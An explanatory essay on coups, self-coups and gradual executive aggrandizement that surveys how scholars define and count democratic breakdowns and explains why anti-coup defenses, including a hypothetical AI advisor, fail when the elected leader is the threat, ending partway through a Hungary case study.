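# Why anti-coup defenses miss self-coups and the gradual growth of executive power

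## What are coups, self-coups and executive aggrandizement?

A coup is an illegal attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the sitting executive (the president or prime minister who heads the government). Rulers have long guarded against coups by promoting officers they trust, keeping rival armed units, and counting on foreign governments to punish anyone who seizes power. These precautions protect the leader from people around him. But an elected leader can also end a democracy himself. In a self-coup, he seizes extra power suddenly and unlawfully, for example by closing the legislature. In executive aggrandizement, he weakens the checks on his office step by step, mostly through legal channels. If either takes the country below a stated minimum standard of democracy, political scientists call the resulting democratic breakdown an incumbent takeover, because the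 elected leader caused it.

"Coup" has the most settled meaning of the three terms. After comparing how 14 studies identified coups, Powell and Thyne (2011) defined a coup as an illegal attempt by people within the state apparatus to unseat the sitting executive. They count a coup as successful if the perpetrators or their agents hold power for at least seven days. They still update their list of coup attempts, and in August 2026 they added a provisional entry for one in Niger.

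*Coup with Adjectives* (Marsteintredet and Malamud, 2019) shows that changing one part of that definition gives a different event. If people outside the state illegally throw out the president, the event is a revolution. If a state body removes him lawfully, it is an impeachment. If someone inside the state acts illegally against the congress or the courts instead of the chief executive, it is a self-coup. A self-coup is close to what the word "coup" first meant. In the seventeenth century, a coup was a prince's exceptional and illegal act against other parts of society, which he justified by the need to restore order. The modern meaning came only after popular sovereignty had separated the ruler from the state.

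Most later writers start from the typology in Bermeo's *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016). She defines backsliding as the weakening or elimination by state actors of the institutions that sustain an existing democracy, and describes six varieties. Three had become rarer since the Cold War: the classic open-ended coup, the "executive coup" (her name for a self-coup, in which a freely elected leader suspends the constitution outright) and blatant election-day fraud. The other three had persisted or grown. In a promissory coup, the plotters oust an elected government in the name of democracy and promise early elections. In strategic manipulation, the government tilts an election long before polling day, for instance by packing the electoral commission or keeping opponents off the ballot. The sixth variety is executive aggrandizement.

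Bermeo distinguishes aggrandizement by how each change is made. It either goes to some kind of vote or comes as a legal decree from a freely elected official, so the leader can present it as the will of the voters. Turkey is her main example. A referendum in 2010 gave the president the power to name fourteen of the seventeen judges on the Constitutional Court. In 2014 a new law let the justice minister appoint members of the council that governs the judiciary, and within six months more than three thousand sitting judges had lost their posts. In 2017 another referendum replaced the parliamentary system with a presidential one under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan.

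Presidents can expand their power by legal means that closely resemble illegal ones. In 2007, 82 percent of voters in an Ecuadorian referendum backed President Rafael Correa's proposal for a constitutional assembly. He then persuaded the assembly to send the sitting Congress into permanent recess and take over its functions. Peru's Congress had also stopped working in 1992, but President Alberto Fujimori shut it by decree, without a referendum behind him, in the case that made the word *autogolpe* (Spanish for self-coup) famous.

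Aggrandizement is a process that may or may not end in an incumbent takeover. Bermeo expects gradual change to produce ambiguous, half-democratic systems more often than outright dictatorship, and she thinks it is easier to reverse. Correa announced in 2015, after mass protests and local election defeats, that he would not run in 2017.

The political scientist Milan Svolik uses a simpler division, sorting democratic breakdowns by who caused them. In *The hunt for stable democracy* (2014), he separates military coups, in which armed or security forces remove an elected government, from "executive takeovers", in which an elected incumbent undermines democracy from within, most often by abolishing or manipulating elections. Nearly all the breakdowns he counted are one or the other. Chile in 1973 was a military coup, while Russia under Vladimir Putin and Venezuela under Hugo Chávez were executive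 takeovers. The division loses some detail, since it puts a decree issued in one evening in the same class as ten years of new statutes. But it captures the distinction that matters most for anti-coup defenses, which is whether the person who ends the democracy is the one those defenses were built to keep in office.

### Three endings for one country

Arvenia is a hypothetical republic. Its voters elect a president to five-year terms, and nobody may serve more than two. Parliament makes the laws, and a constitutional court can strike them down. The army, the police and the intelligence service answer to the president.

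In a coup, for example, a group of colonels might spend months privately sounding out battalion commanders. Then, in one night, their soldiers arrest the president at his residence and occupy the state broadcaster. By morning, a colonel announces the members of a provisional government.

In a self-coup, the president seizes power while army officers stay in their barracks. For example, the opposition wins a majority in parliament and blocks the president's budget. He goes on television, accuses the opposition of treason, suspends the constitution and sends police to lock the chamber. The next day he starts to rule by decree.

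Executive aggrandizement happens gradually. Arvenia's president wins his second election, and his party wins parliament with him. In the first year, parliament lowers the retirement age for judges, and he fills the vacancies on the constitutional court. In the second year, a boundary commission full of his appointees redraws the electoral districts. At the next parliamentary election, his party wins 51 percent of the vote but two thirds of the seats, which is enough to amend the constitution. The party extends his current term from five years to seven and removes the limit on re-election, and the new judges uphold both changes. Newspapers cover every vote. Arvenian lawyers could still disagree in good faith about when their country stopped being a democracy, or whether it has.

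| | Coup | Self-coup | Executive aggrandizement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | The colonels | The president | The president, with his party in parliament |
| Is there a single day on which it happens? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Are the steps legal? | No | No, though he may claim emergency powers | Mostly |
| Is it secret? | Until it starts | The planning may be; the act is public | No, parliament debates and publishes each step |
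| Who commands the bodies that should respond? | The president, who wants them to act | The president, whom they would have to stop | The president, who has also chosen the judges |

The bottom row needs a qualification. Verdict's *The Selfie Coup* (2020), a legal commentary, describes the leaders of self-coups as already in firm control of the government and its entire security apparatus. They usually do have formal control, but their subordinates may disobey, and some institutions are outside their command. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024, he sent soldiers to the National Assembly, but 190 members got inside and voted unanimously to end martial law, including 18 from his own party.

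### Where scholars' labels conflict

Arvenia's endings fit neatly into separate categories because they are invented. Real cases can fit more than one category, and scholars have used different names for the same events or the same name for different events. Marsteintredet and Malamud dislike the word "self-coup" because it suggests a leader striking at himself, when the harm falls on others. They think "incumbent takeover" may be the better name, but concede that "self-coup" is too well established to replace. Svolik's "executive takeover" means the same thing as "incumbent takeover" in his journal article, *Which Democracies Will Last?* (2014).

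"Incumbent takeover" now also has a wider meaning. In *Incumbent takeovers*, Baturo and Tolstrup (2023) apply it to power grabs by leaders of both democracies and dictatorships, such as Viktor Orbán in Hungary and Xi Jinping in China. Svolik's narrower meaning, which covers only takeovers of democracies, is the relevant one for how democracies end.

Scholars disagree most sharply about leaders who outstay their terms. Zhu (2024), in *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, defines an "autocoup" as the extension of a leader's time in office beyond the original limit by extra-constitutional means. Zhu reasons that because a coup cuts a leader's tenure short, its opposite should prolong it. Zhu adds that tenure is easier to measure than power, and that leaders have little reason to accumulate powers for their successors. An older label, "overstay", also covers staying past the maximum term, but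 Zhu objects that it does not imply that anything unlawful has happened.

This definition gives odd results, both in what it excludes and in what it includes. Fujimori's closure of Congress in 1992, the textbook self-coup, counts as an autocoup only once the 1993 constitution allowed him a second term. Putin's move from the presidency to the premiership in 2008 does count, although he did not obviously break any law. The definition makes autocoups easier to measure, but it seems a serious drawback that a president who closed parliament in his first year and left office on schedule would not have committed one.

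John Chin and Joe Wright, who compile a dataset of coups, defined self-coups in Asia Times in December 2024. In their definition, a leader takes or sponsors illegal action against others in the regime, such as the courts or parliament, to stay in office longer or gain power. They include Yoon's martial law and President Kais Saied's dismissal of Tunisia's parliament in 2021. They exclude Evo Morales of Bolivia, who got past his term limit in 2017 with the courts' approval, because the procedure was constitutional even if the result damaged democracy. Arvenia's patient president therefore never commits a self-coup under their definition, although he commits an autocoup under Zhu's on the day he lengthens his term.

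*Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith, 2024) also limits the term "self-coup" to rapid power grabs and treats incremental, quasi-legal ones as a related, overlapping category. This boundary is more useful because a sudden, unlawful act gives soldiers, judges and foreign governments something definite to refuse or condemn, unlike a term extension that parliament and the courts have approved. Such an extension is better classed as executive aggrandizement.

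Self-coups can be hard to separate even from ordinary coups. The Cline Center, a research group at the University of Illinois, includes "auto-coups" in its coup dataset, while Powell and Thyne's definition excludes them. The Cline Center codes one event, whose identifier appears to refer to the United States on 6 January 2021, as both an auto-coup and a dissident coup.

The number of self-coups depends on the definition used. Zhu lists 83 autocoups from 1945 to 2023, Goldsmith lists 147 self-coups from 1950 to 2022, and Baturo and Tolstrup list 495 takeover events from 1918 to 2019. Chin and Wright count 46 since 1945 by democratically elected leaders alone. These figures don't contradict each other, but a claim that self-coups are common or rare means little unless readers know which list it is based on.

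### Kinds of anti-coup defense

An anti-coup defense is any measure meant to prevent, detect or defeat a coup. Some of these measures are coup-proofing, a ruler's own arrangements for making a coup by his security forces harder. Zhu names coup-proofing as the most prominent form of prevention, and notes that its limits are well documented. The main kinds of defense are these:

- Selecting and watching officers: the leader promotes people he believes loyal, moves or retires the others, and has someone report on them all.
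- Counterbalancing: he divides armed force among rival units, such as a regular army and a separate presidential guard, so that one can block another.
- Detecting plots: an intelligence service looks for the private meetings, messages and troop movements that come before a seizure of power.
- Outside penalties: foreign governments and regional bodies threaten to cut aid or suspend a country's membership after a coup, a threat that Bermeo credits with driving down the number of coups.
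- AI advice: an AI strategic advisor, meaning an AI system that plans, predicts opponents' moves and recommends political or security action at or above the level of human experts, could warn the leader of a plot and propose a response.

Apart from the outside penalties, every defense on that list answers to the leader. This isn't a problem when the colonels attempt a coup, because Arvenia's president holds office lawfully and keeping him there also keeps the constitution in force. When he issues the decree, he is acting against the constitution, but the guard and the intelligence service still take their orders from him.

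The two dangers are also linked. Bermeo points out that Correa's three elected predecessors all lost office early, and she sees his concentration of power, like Erdoğan's, as partly a defense against early removal. Fear of an executive takeover can also lead to a coup. In Honduras in 2009, President Manuel Zelaya's attempt to change the constitution to allow re-election set off the military coup that removed him. In Egypt, Mohamed Morsi gave himself broad powers by decree within months of winning the presidency in 2012, and the army deposed him the next summer. Svolik notes that nobody will ever know whether Morsi would have allowed another competitive election. A defense that stopped the Egyptian generals would have kept an elected president in office, and perhaps also let him continue a takeover already under way.

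For any anti-coup defense, from a loyalty check on a colonel to an AI advisor in the president's office, we should ask whether it protects the constitutional order or the person who currently holds power under it.

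## Do most democratic breakdowns now come from elected leaders?

By most counts, elected leaders have caused most democratic breakdowns since about 2000. Over the whole history of modern democracy, military coups were the more common cause, so it made sense to guard against them first. Svolik counted 90 breakdowns between 1789 and 2008 and attributed 55 (61 percent) to military coups and 27 (30 percent) to elected leaders. Of the other eight, six came during civil wars and two during popular uprisings.

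So the claim can hold only for recent decades. Even then, the size of the majority depends on the year the count starts, how free a country must be to qualify as a democracy, and when a slowly eroding democracy is judged to have ended. The main counts also stop in 2018 or 2019, just before soldiers seized power in several countries, most of them African.

### How the danger changes as a democracy ages

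Scholars long treated all democratic breakdowns as one kind of event. Ko Maeda's *Two Modes of Democratic Breakdown* (2010) was an early exception. Maeda separated breakdowns caused by incumbents from those caused by outsiders and used a competing-risks analysis, a method that medical researchers also use when patients can die of more than one disease. Each democracy faces both risks every year, but once one of them ends it, the other can no longer be observed. If the army overthrows a democracy in its tenth year, we know that no elected leader had ended it before then, but not whether one would have done so later.

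Svolik added the question of age. Political scientists call a democracy "consolidated" once it has become unlikely to collapse, but nobody can observe consolidation directly. He therefore inferred it from the record of which democracies died, how, and how old they were. His tool is a change-point model. In simplified form, it works like this:

- A new democracy runs some yearly risk of breakdown, h₁.
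- At some age, T, the risk may shift to a different level, h₂, and stay there.
- The researcher looks for the values of h₁, h₂ and T that best fit the record, and checks whether they fit better than a risk that never changes.

Svolik accepts that democracies consolidate only if the fall from h₁ to h₂ is large, lasting and statistically significant.

Svolik found that a democracy's yearly risk of falling to a coup drops from 1 in 33 to 1 in 200 after about two decades. Over twenty years, a democracy would have a 46 percent chance of falling to a coup at the higher risk and a little under 10 percent at the lower one. He found no such drop for takeovers by elected leaders.

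The two dangers also threaten different countries, though both are greater in poor and stagnating economies. Coups are most likely in former military dictatorships, while takeovers tend to happen in new democracies that are rich in natural resources or have a presidential constitution. Venezuela had both oil and a presidential constitution, but its democracy was one of the longest-lived in Latin America when Hugo Chávez won office, and it still broke down.

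The result for takeovers is less certain than the result for coups. It rests on only 27 cases in more than two centuries, so a model could miss a real drop in risk. Estimates based on the past also can't account for changes in how people carry out coups, such as those AI might bring.

If the pattern is right, the share of breakdowns caused by leaders rises as the world's democracies grow older, even if leaders are no more dangerous than before. Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly risk of a takeover is 1 in 100 whatever a democracy's age. Of the breakdowns caused by coups or takeovers, takeovers would then account for a quarter in young democracies and two thirds in old ones.

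### What the newer counts include

*Polarization versus Democracy* (Svolik 2019) uses the yearly ratings of Freedom House, an American organization that classes countries as Free, Partly Free or Not Free. Freedom House downgraded countries from Free or Partly Free 197 times between 1973 and 2018, and Svolik sorted these downgrades by cause. He attributed 88 to elected leaders and 46 to military coups. He did not count another 50 as democratic breakdowns: in 15 nobody had elected the executive, in 21 political instability was eroding the state's authority, and in 14 a civil conflict was escalating. He could not classify the remaining 13. Elected leaders therefore caused about two thirds of the 134 breakdowns attributed to either leaders or coups. Svolik reports that they have caused four out of five breakdowns since the 2000s.

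Treisman (2021), in *Is democracy in danger?*, compared three lists of democracies. He counted countries as democracies on the Polity list if they scored 6 or more on its scale of −10 to +10, and on the Freedom House list if they were rated Free. The third list, the Lexical Index of Electoral Democracy (LIED), is based on whether a country holds competitive elections in which virtually all adults may vote. He classified the cause of each breakdown on the Polity and Freedom House lists himself, using Svolik's definitions of a coup and a takeover. LIED already includes the causes.

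A later count in *Why Democracies Survive* (Brownlee and Miao, 2022) used LIED and covered democracies that had lasted at least three years. It found 28 breakdowns from 2000 to 2019. At least 18 were takeovers, made up of seven of the eight breakdowns that followed a period of measurable decline and more than ten of the other 20.

| Count | Period | What a country must lose | Share caused by coups | Share caused by elected leaders |
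|---|---|---|---|---|
| Svolik | 1789–2008 | Democracy, as he defines it | 61% | 30% |
| Treisman, LIED | From the early 1800s | Competitive elections with universal suffrage | 51% | 39% |
| Treisman, Polity | From the early 1800s | A score of 6 or more | 44% | 49% |
| Svolik | 1973–2018 | A rating of Free or Partly Free | 23% | 45% |
| Treisman, Freedom House | From 1972 | A rating of Free | 23% | 76% |
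| Brownlee and Miao | 2000–2019 | Competitive elections with universal suffrage | At most 36%, including foreign occupations | At least 64% |

Much of the difference between estimates comes from the year the count begins. In LIED, elected leaders account for 39 percent of breakdowns when the count begins in the early 1800s and at least 64 percent when it begins in 2000. Longer counts include the decades when generals regularly overthrew elected governments, which lowers the share attributed to elected leaders.

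The threshold for counting a country as a democracy matters almost as much. If only countries that Freedom House rates Free qualify, a leader can cause a breakdown by weakening the courts and the press while he still faces an election he could lose. Hungary counts as a breakdown by this measure because Freedom House downgraded it to Partly Free in 2019, but Brownlee and Miao noted in 2022 that only one major research team had classed it as an autocracy. A high threshold therefore adds takeovers by elected leaders to the count. It also removes coups, because they often occur in countries that were never rated Free.

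Svolik's two counts differ even for the Cold War. In the first, coups were the main way democracies broke down during that period. In the second, takeovers were already slightly more common than coups before the 1990s. The second count starts only in 1973, but it also includes falls from Partly Free to Not Free. Among these are cases where elected leaders ended partly democratic systems that a stricter list would leave out.

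Svolik's 45 percent is lower than Treisman's 76 percent largely because Svolik's 197 cases include 63 that he blamed on neither soldiers nor elected leaders. Without them, his figure is 66 percent.

### When does a slow breakdown count?

Any recent count of democratic breakdowns misses takeovers by elected leaders that are still under way, but it includes every coup up to its last year, because coups can be dated immediately. Brownlee and Miao put the end of Turkish democracy somewhere between 2016 and 2018, "depending on whom you ask". Freedom House rated Turkey Not Free only in 2018, when Recep Tayyip Erdoğan had been prime minister and then president for more than a decade. A count that stopped in 2015 would have left Turkey out.

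*Cases of Democratic Breakdown*, an unsigned list on a University of Washington site, gives 54 breakdowns between 1951 and 2003 and labels six of them "auto-coups". It labels none as gradual and omits both Russia and Venezuela. The list is weak evidence because it is anonymous, but it illustrates what a count misses when it requires a single decisive act.

Whether gradual cases count matters most for recent years. Bermeo names five self-coups in the 1990s, in Peru, Armenia, Belarus, Zambia and Haiti, but only one in a democracy between 2000 and 2013, in Niger. Without the gradual cases, elected leaders would account for very few breakdowns in those years, so they are responsible for the majority of modern breakdowns only if executive aggrandizement is counted.

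The lists of self-coups and autocoups by Zhu, Goldsmith, and Baturo and Tolstrup cannot show whether most democratic breakdowns now come from elected leaders, because they count power grabs rather than breakdowns. Many of these grabs happened in dictatorships, and a president's attempt to grab power can fail, as Yoon's did in South Korea.

Some breakdowns involve both an elected president and the military. In Panama in 1951, President Arnulfo Arias dissolved parliament, abrogated the constitution and suspended supreme court judges, and the army then overthrew him. Treisman codes only the first change in a year, so he records a takeover, but he would have recorded a coup if he had coded the last. In Uruguay in 1973, President Juan María Bordaberry dissolved Congress under pressure from the military. The unsigned list labels this an "auto-coup w/ military", which is fair, but the case doesn't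 fit a table with one column for soldiers and one for presidents.

### Fewer coups or more takeovers?

Treisman thinks the share of democratic breakdowns caused by leaders has risen almost entirely because soldiers end fewer democracies, rather than because leaders end more. On all three of his lists, the yearly rate at which coups end democracies has fallen sharply, while the rate at which incumbents end them is not unusually high by historical standards.

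Brownlee and Miao find both fewer coups and more takeovers by elected leaders. They analyzed 235 periods of democracy between 1920 and 2019, using a regression that controls for national wealth. They estimate that since 2000 a democracy's yearly chance of falling to a coup has been 0.9 percentage points lower, and its chance of falling to a takeover 0.6 points higher. On balance, the average democracy's yearly risk has been about 0.4 points lower. They disagree with Treisman about whether elected leaders have become more dangerous, but both find that coups have declined by at least as much as any rise in takeovers.

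Both accounts support the claim that the danger of coups has shrunk while the danger from elected leaders has not. This is a narrower claim than "democracy is dying at the hands of its leaders", but it is enough to make a defense that covers only coups look dated, even if democracies as a group are no more fragile than they were.

A widely cited pair of numbers seems to point to something worse. *Deterring Dictatorship* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2020) identified 96 episodes of "autocratization" in democracies and reported that 36 democracies had died in this way since 1992. It used ratings of political institutions by thousands of country experts, collected by Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg. The 96 episodes go back to 1900, and 59 of them began after 1992.

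Both numbers may include declines caused by coups as well as by elected leaders, because an episode is defined only by how far a country's score falls on V-Dem's electoral democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1. An episode begins when the score falls by at least 0.01 in a year, and it qualifies if the total decline reaches at least 0.10. Boese and colleagues argue that gradual attacks by elected leaders have become more typical, but the 36 deaths were not necessarily all incumbent takeovers.

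There were also more democracies that could break down. When the current wave began in 1993, by V-Dem's dating, 41 percent of countries were democracies, compared with 19 percent at the start of the previous wave. Boese and colleagues reply that autocratization isn't random, because leaders and parties choose to pursue it. This is true, but about twice as many elected leaders were in a position to make that choice.

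### The dispute over expert ratings

Slow takeovers are also harder to measure than coups, because somebody has to judge whether an election was fair or a court independent. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Little and Meng asked whether those judgments had made the world look less democratic than it is. They used indicators that well-informed people should agree on, such as whether the ruling party lost an election.

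Little and Meng found few signs of global decline on these indicators. Ruling parties and leaders had lost office at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s, though Little and Meng reason that they should be winning more elections if elected leaders everywhere were entrenching themselves. Winners' vote shares had, if anything, fallen. Constitutional limits on executives had held steady or grown slightly, and leaders were not evading term limits more often than before. Governments had jailed more journalists since the early 2000s, but fewer journalists had been killed for their work.

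One possible explanation is that the experts who rate countries have become stricter. News coverage of backsliding has grown, and an expert who reads constantly about Hungary may start to see the same pattern in other countries. V-Dem's statistical model corrects for experts who are harsher or more lenient than their colleagues, but it assumes that each expert's standards stay the same over time.

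Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues replied on behalf of V-Dem in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*. They point out that V-Dem's experts answer narrow questions, on election violence for example, rather than rating "democracy" itself. Each possible answer has a written definition, and general pessimism would have to affect many answers at once to move the index. Tests for growing pessimism found no evidence of it. They concede that if all of a country's experts became stricter together, the model would probably not correct for it. Since 2020, V-Dem has also asked new experts to rate selected years back to 1900, so that they judge the present against a longer history.

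They also argue that the objective indicators are poorly suited to detecting recent backsliding. Most of it comes from elected leaders who gradually weaken courts, media and civic groups, which may not affect vote counts. Among countries that V-Dem rates as reasonably democratic, its scores barely correlate (0.16) with an index built from Little and Meng's indicators. V-Dem's data show no clear global trend over single years, but between 2012 and 2022 scores clearly fell in 32 countries and clearly rose in 11.

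Knutsen and colleagues are more convincing about what election results can reveal. Arvenia's ruling party won only 51 percent of the vote in its redrawn districts, which would hardly stand out in a table of winners' vote shares. Little and Meng are right that this makes the evidence for slow takeovers weaker than the evidence for coups. If experts have become stricter, they have recorded more takeovers without changing the number of coups, which would exaggerate the share of breakdowns attributed to elected leaders.

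This probably matters less for breakdowns than for milder backsliding. Little and Meng mostly report averages across all countries, while Brownlee and Miao found only 28 breakdowns in twenty years. A global average could stay flat even if elected leaders caused most of those 28. *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng's closing reply (2024), says that everyone in the debate agrees that backsliding and breakdown are happening in at least some countries.

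### Erosion often stops short of breakdown

Even a real decline in democracy need not end in an incumbent takeover. Treisman found that the share of countries that were democracies was at or near its highest level ever. By Polity's standard it was a record 61 percent in 2018. The Freedom House and V-Dem figures had slipped a few points from their peaks, but only to levels first reached in the mid-1990s, when people were celebrating democracy's triumph. *Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave* similarly criticizes early warnings of decline, arguing that some observers had expected democracy to keep spreading and mistook a halt for a retreat.

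Brownlee and Miao then asked how often erosion leads to breakdown. They defined backsliding as a net fall of 0.1 in V-Dem's electoral democracy score over some part of 2000–2019. Thirty countries met this definition, and democracy survived in 22 of them. They called backsliding a "generally nonfatal ailment".

Boese and colleagues used the same index and the same minimum decline and came close to the opposite conclusion. Of their 96 episodes since 1900, 65 ended in breakdown, 19 stopped short of it, and 12 were still unresolved. The period covered explains part of the difference, but the two studies also define breakdown differently. Boese and colleagues measure both decline and breakdown with V-Dem's ratings, so a falling score can itself count as a breakdown. Brownlee and Miao identify breakdowns with LIED, which classifies a country as a democracy as long as its elections remain competitive.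 They also count a country as a survivor if it was still a democracy in 2019, when some of these leaders may still have been weakening it.

Wealth predicts whether a democracy will survive better than any other factor in Brownlee and Miao's data. With an income of $1,000 per person, excluding oil and mineral rents, a democracy has slightly more than a one-in-three chance of lasting twenty years. The chance rises to 75 percent at $10,000 and 97 percent at $20,000. Nearly three quarters of the breakdowns since 2000 happened in countries with less than $6,602 per person. So elected leaders who end democracies typically do so in poor countries that get little foreign news coverage.

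Still, the best-known exception to the pattern that rich democracies survive involved an elected leader. In 1997 Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi observed that no democracy richer than Argentina was in 1975 had ever fallen. Turkey was 70 percent richer than that when Erdoğan's government stopped meeting the minimum standard for democracy. Brownlee and Miao wrote in 2022 that democracies above the Argentine level still appeared safe from military coups, but that wealth had not protected them as well from civilian leaders.

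The United States is now the hardest test of the optimistic view. Treisman estimated that its risk of breakdown was extremely low, far below that of any democracy that had failed. Brownlee and Miao counted Donald Trump's departure from office in 2021 as a sign of resilience, and quoted Robert Kaufman and Stephan Haggard's observation that outright returns to authoritarian rule were almost unknown in developed countries. Six years after making that observation, Kaufman (2025) wrote in *Democratic Resilience in the United States* that Trump's second term was a devastating attack on American democracy and that it was too soon to predict the outcome. The low historical risk is still evidence of resilience, but there is little data on what happens when the leader of such a rich, long-established democracy seriously tries to undermine it.

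### Coups since 2020

Military takeovers still happen. Soldiers have seized power at least eleven times since 2020: in Mali in August 2020 and again in May 2021; in Myanmar, Guinea and Sudan in 2021; twice in Burkina Faso in 2022; in Niger and Gabon in 2023; and in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau in late 2025.

Fewer than half of these coups clearly ended a democracy. Those in Mali in 2020, Burkina Faso in January 2022 and Niger in 2023 removed presidents who had won contested elections, and Myanmar's generals seized power as a newly elected parliament was about to sit. The second coups in Mali and Burkina Faso removed transitional rulers whom earlier coups had brought in. Sudan had no elected government, as civilians and the military were sharing power during a transition. In Gabon, one family had held the presidency for more than half a century.

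Guinea is harder to classify. President Alpha Condé came to power through an election, but he then changed the constitution and won a third term before the army removed him. Guinea-Bissau's president had dissolved parliament two years before the coup there. Madagascar's president had won a disputed election in 2023, and young protesters had been demanding his resignation for weeks when the army took over. A generous count might add Guinea-Bissau and Madagascar to the four clear cases, for a total of six.

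The four clear cases fit Svolik's model well. All were poor countries with a history of military rule, and none had kept elected government for the two decades or so after which the risk of a coup falls. They are not evidence that older democracies have become vulnerable to military coups again.

The six coups make "four out of every five" look too high for the years since 2020, but elected leaders still account for most breakdowns. Even if we add all six coups to Brownlee and Miao's 28 breakdowns, and no takeovers by elected leaders after 2019, elected leaders would still have caused at least 18 of 34.

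Whether the newest cases count as democratic breakdowns again depends on the threshold for democracy. Freedom House rated none of the countries on the list of coups Free in the year before the coup, so none of these coups would count as the end of a democracy on the strictest of Treisman's measures. Tunisia would count, because Freedom House rated it Free until 2021, when President Kais Saied suspended its parliament.

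## Why does a defense built to catch plotters not see the leader as a threat?

Carothers and Hartnett (2024), in *Misunderstanding Democratic Backsliding*, argue that democracies backslide more because they fail to restrain the "predatory political ambitions" of certain elected leaders than because they fail to deliver what voters want. An anti-coup defense restrains almost everyone near the top of the state except the leader. This gap results from how such defenses are designed, and would exist even if every officer and analyst involved were honest.

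### The five parts of a detection defense

Suppose Arvenia's president sets up an office to detect coups. Its designers have to decide whom it protects, whom it suspects, what triggers an alert, what evidence its analysts read and who responds. On each question, the answer that works against plotting colonels fails when the president is the threat.

An anti-coup office's founding statute may mention "the constitutional order", but in practice the office protects the president. Its analysts need something they can check every day, and it is easy to check whether the president is safely in office. He is still safely in office on the day he closes parliament, so by their usual measure nothing is wrong.

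The people under suspicion are those who could remove the president, such as battalion commanders, the defense minister and the head of the guard. Nobody opens a file on the president himself, because that would look like insubordination and because he reads the files.

The alarm goes off when someone tries to remove the executive illegally. A president who takes over the powers of parliament removes nobody from the executive. (Treaties against coups raise the same problem of definition.)

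The analysts look for signs of secrecy, such as private meetings, unexplained payments, and troops moving outside the training schedule. An AI tool trained to find the same patterns would do the same. A president who expands his power step by step does it in public. The analysts could read every bill, but they have no reason to treat one on judges' pensions as part of a plot. A good intelligence service might notice a self-coup, however, because someone has to plan it.

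Even if analysts concluded that the president was a threat, their report would go to the president. This reporting line works against plotting colonels, because the president can order the guard to arrest them. But an analyst who wanted to warn parliament about the president would have to go outside the chain of command, and would probably break the law on official secrets.

Monitoring the military for plots can fail badly when the plan comes from the president, as it did in South Korea. The country's Defense Counterintelligence Command watches the armed forces for disloyalty, including coup plots. When President Yoon declared martial law in December 2024, the command was one of the units that took part, so the officers best placed to detect the plan were helping to carry it out. Prosecutors later charged the command's leader, Yeo In-hyung.

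Fixing only one part of the defense achieves little. If Arvenia's designers add the president to the list of suspects, the alarm still goes off only when someone tries to remove him. If they also make the alarm cover attacks on parliament, the guard still takes orders from the president. He doesn't command foreign governments, but they still have to decide which of his acts deserves a penalty.

### An alarm that ten small steps never set off

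Gradual change is a further problem that would remain even if the office were independent. Suppose the courts, parliament, the press, the electoral commission and the term limit together place 100 points of constraint on Arvenia's president, and the alarm fires when a single act removes at least 20 points. If he closes parliament by decree and removes 40, the alarm fires.

Suppose the constraints on a leader total 100 points, and an alarm fires if a single act removes 20. A patient leader can remove 8 points in each of ten acts without setting off the alarm, leaving only 20 points of constraint. If the alarm instead adds up all losses since a fixed starting date, it fires at the third act, when the losses reach 24 points and 76 remain.

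Other designs fall between these two:

| What fires the alarm | When it fires | Constraint left at that point |
|---|---|---|
| One act removes 20 points | Never | 20 after all ten acts |
| One act removes 20 percent of what is left | Ninth act | 28 |
| Losses within a year reach 20 points, and he acts twice a year | Never | 20 after all ten acts |
| Losses within a year reach 20 points, and he acts three times a year | Third act | 76 |
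| Losses since a fixed date reach 20 points | Third act | 76 |

The yearly alarm detects speed, so the president can avoid setting it off by moving slowly. The proportional alarm goes off eventually, but by then he has probably chosen most of the people who would respond. Only the alarm with a fixed baseline catches him early whatever his pace. The minimum total decline that Boese and colleagues require works roughly the same way.

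A fixed baseline has its own drawbacks. It treats every constraint that existed on the starting date as worth keeping. If Arvenia had an unelected upper house that could veto budgets, a president who abolished it might set off the alarm even though the change made the country more democratic. The president will also want to choose who assigns the points.

Simple addition can also understate the threat. Filling the constitutional court may be worth 8 points on the day it happens, but it also makes the next nine acts easier, because the new judges will review them. A good scorer would have to consider how the changes affect one another.

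### How leaders weaken constraints lawfully

David Landau's *Abusive Constitutionalism* (2013) describes how leaders amend or replace a constitution to make the state significantly less democratic. These leaders use the constitution's own procedure for change, so a court that checks only whether parliament followed the rules will find that it did.

Ozan Varol's *Stealth Authoritarianism* (2015) describes how governments misuse ordinary laws. A government sues a newspaper for libel instead of censoring it, prosecutes an opponent for tax evasion instead of for his opinions, and tightens voting rules while saying it is preventing fraud. Healthy democracies also have libel suits, tax prosecutions and rules against fraud, so an outsider must show that the government is using them for a bad purpose, which is much harder than showing that it broke the law.

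Kim Lane Scheppele coined the word "Frankenstate" for a government assembled from rules that each exist in some respectable democracy but have a very different effect together. When critics object to one rule, the government can name a country that has it. A checklist of forbidden features will therefore miss the danger. In *Autocratic Legalism* (2018), she describes elected leaders who use their mandates and the law to dismantle the constitutional system they inherited.

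A defense that responds only to illegal acts fails against all of these methods, because the leader and his party write the law. But treating every legal change as suspicious would be useless, because voters elect governments to change the law.

### Hungary from 2010 to 2026

Hungary is the clearest example of an attempt to take over by passing laws. In April 2010, Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its small ally won about 53 percent of the vote and 263 of the 386 seats in parliament. That was just over the two thirds they needed to amend the constitution, so Orbán could make almost any change lawful before he made it.

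Viktor Orbán began with Hungary's Constitutional Court. Under the old rules, a nominee needed the support of a committee on which the parties had equal weight. In the summer of 2010, parliament changed the rules so that the governing parties could nominate judges alone. When the court struck down a retroactive tax that autumn, parliament took away its power to review most laws on taxes and the budget. It then enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15. A new media law created a regulator, and the governing majority chose all its members for nine-year terms.

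In April 2011 Fidesz and its ally passed a new constitution with no support from other parties and no referendum. Parliament also lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which forced out about a tenth of the judiciary, including many senior judges. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against the change in November 2012, but it treated the change as age discrimination, the category that fit it best, and did not address the larger pattern. By then the government had filled many of the posts, and many of the judges took compensation instead of returning.

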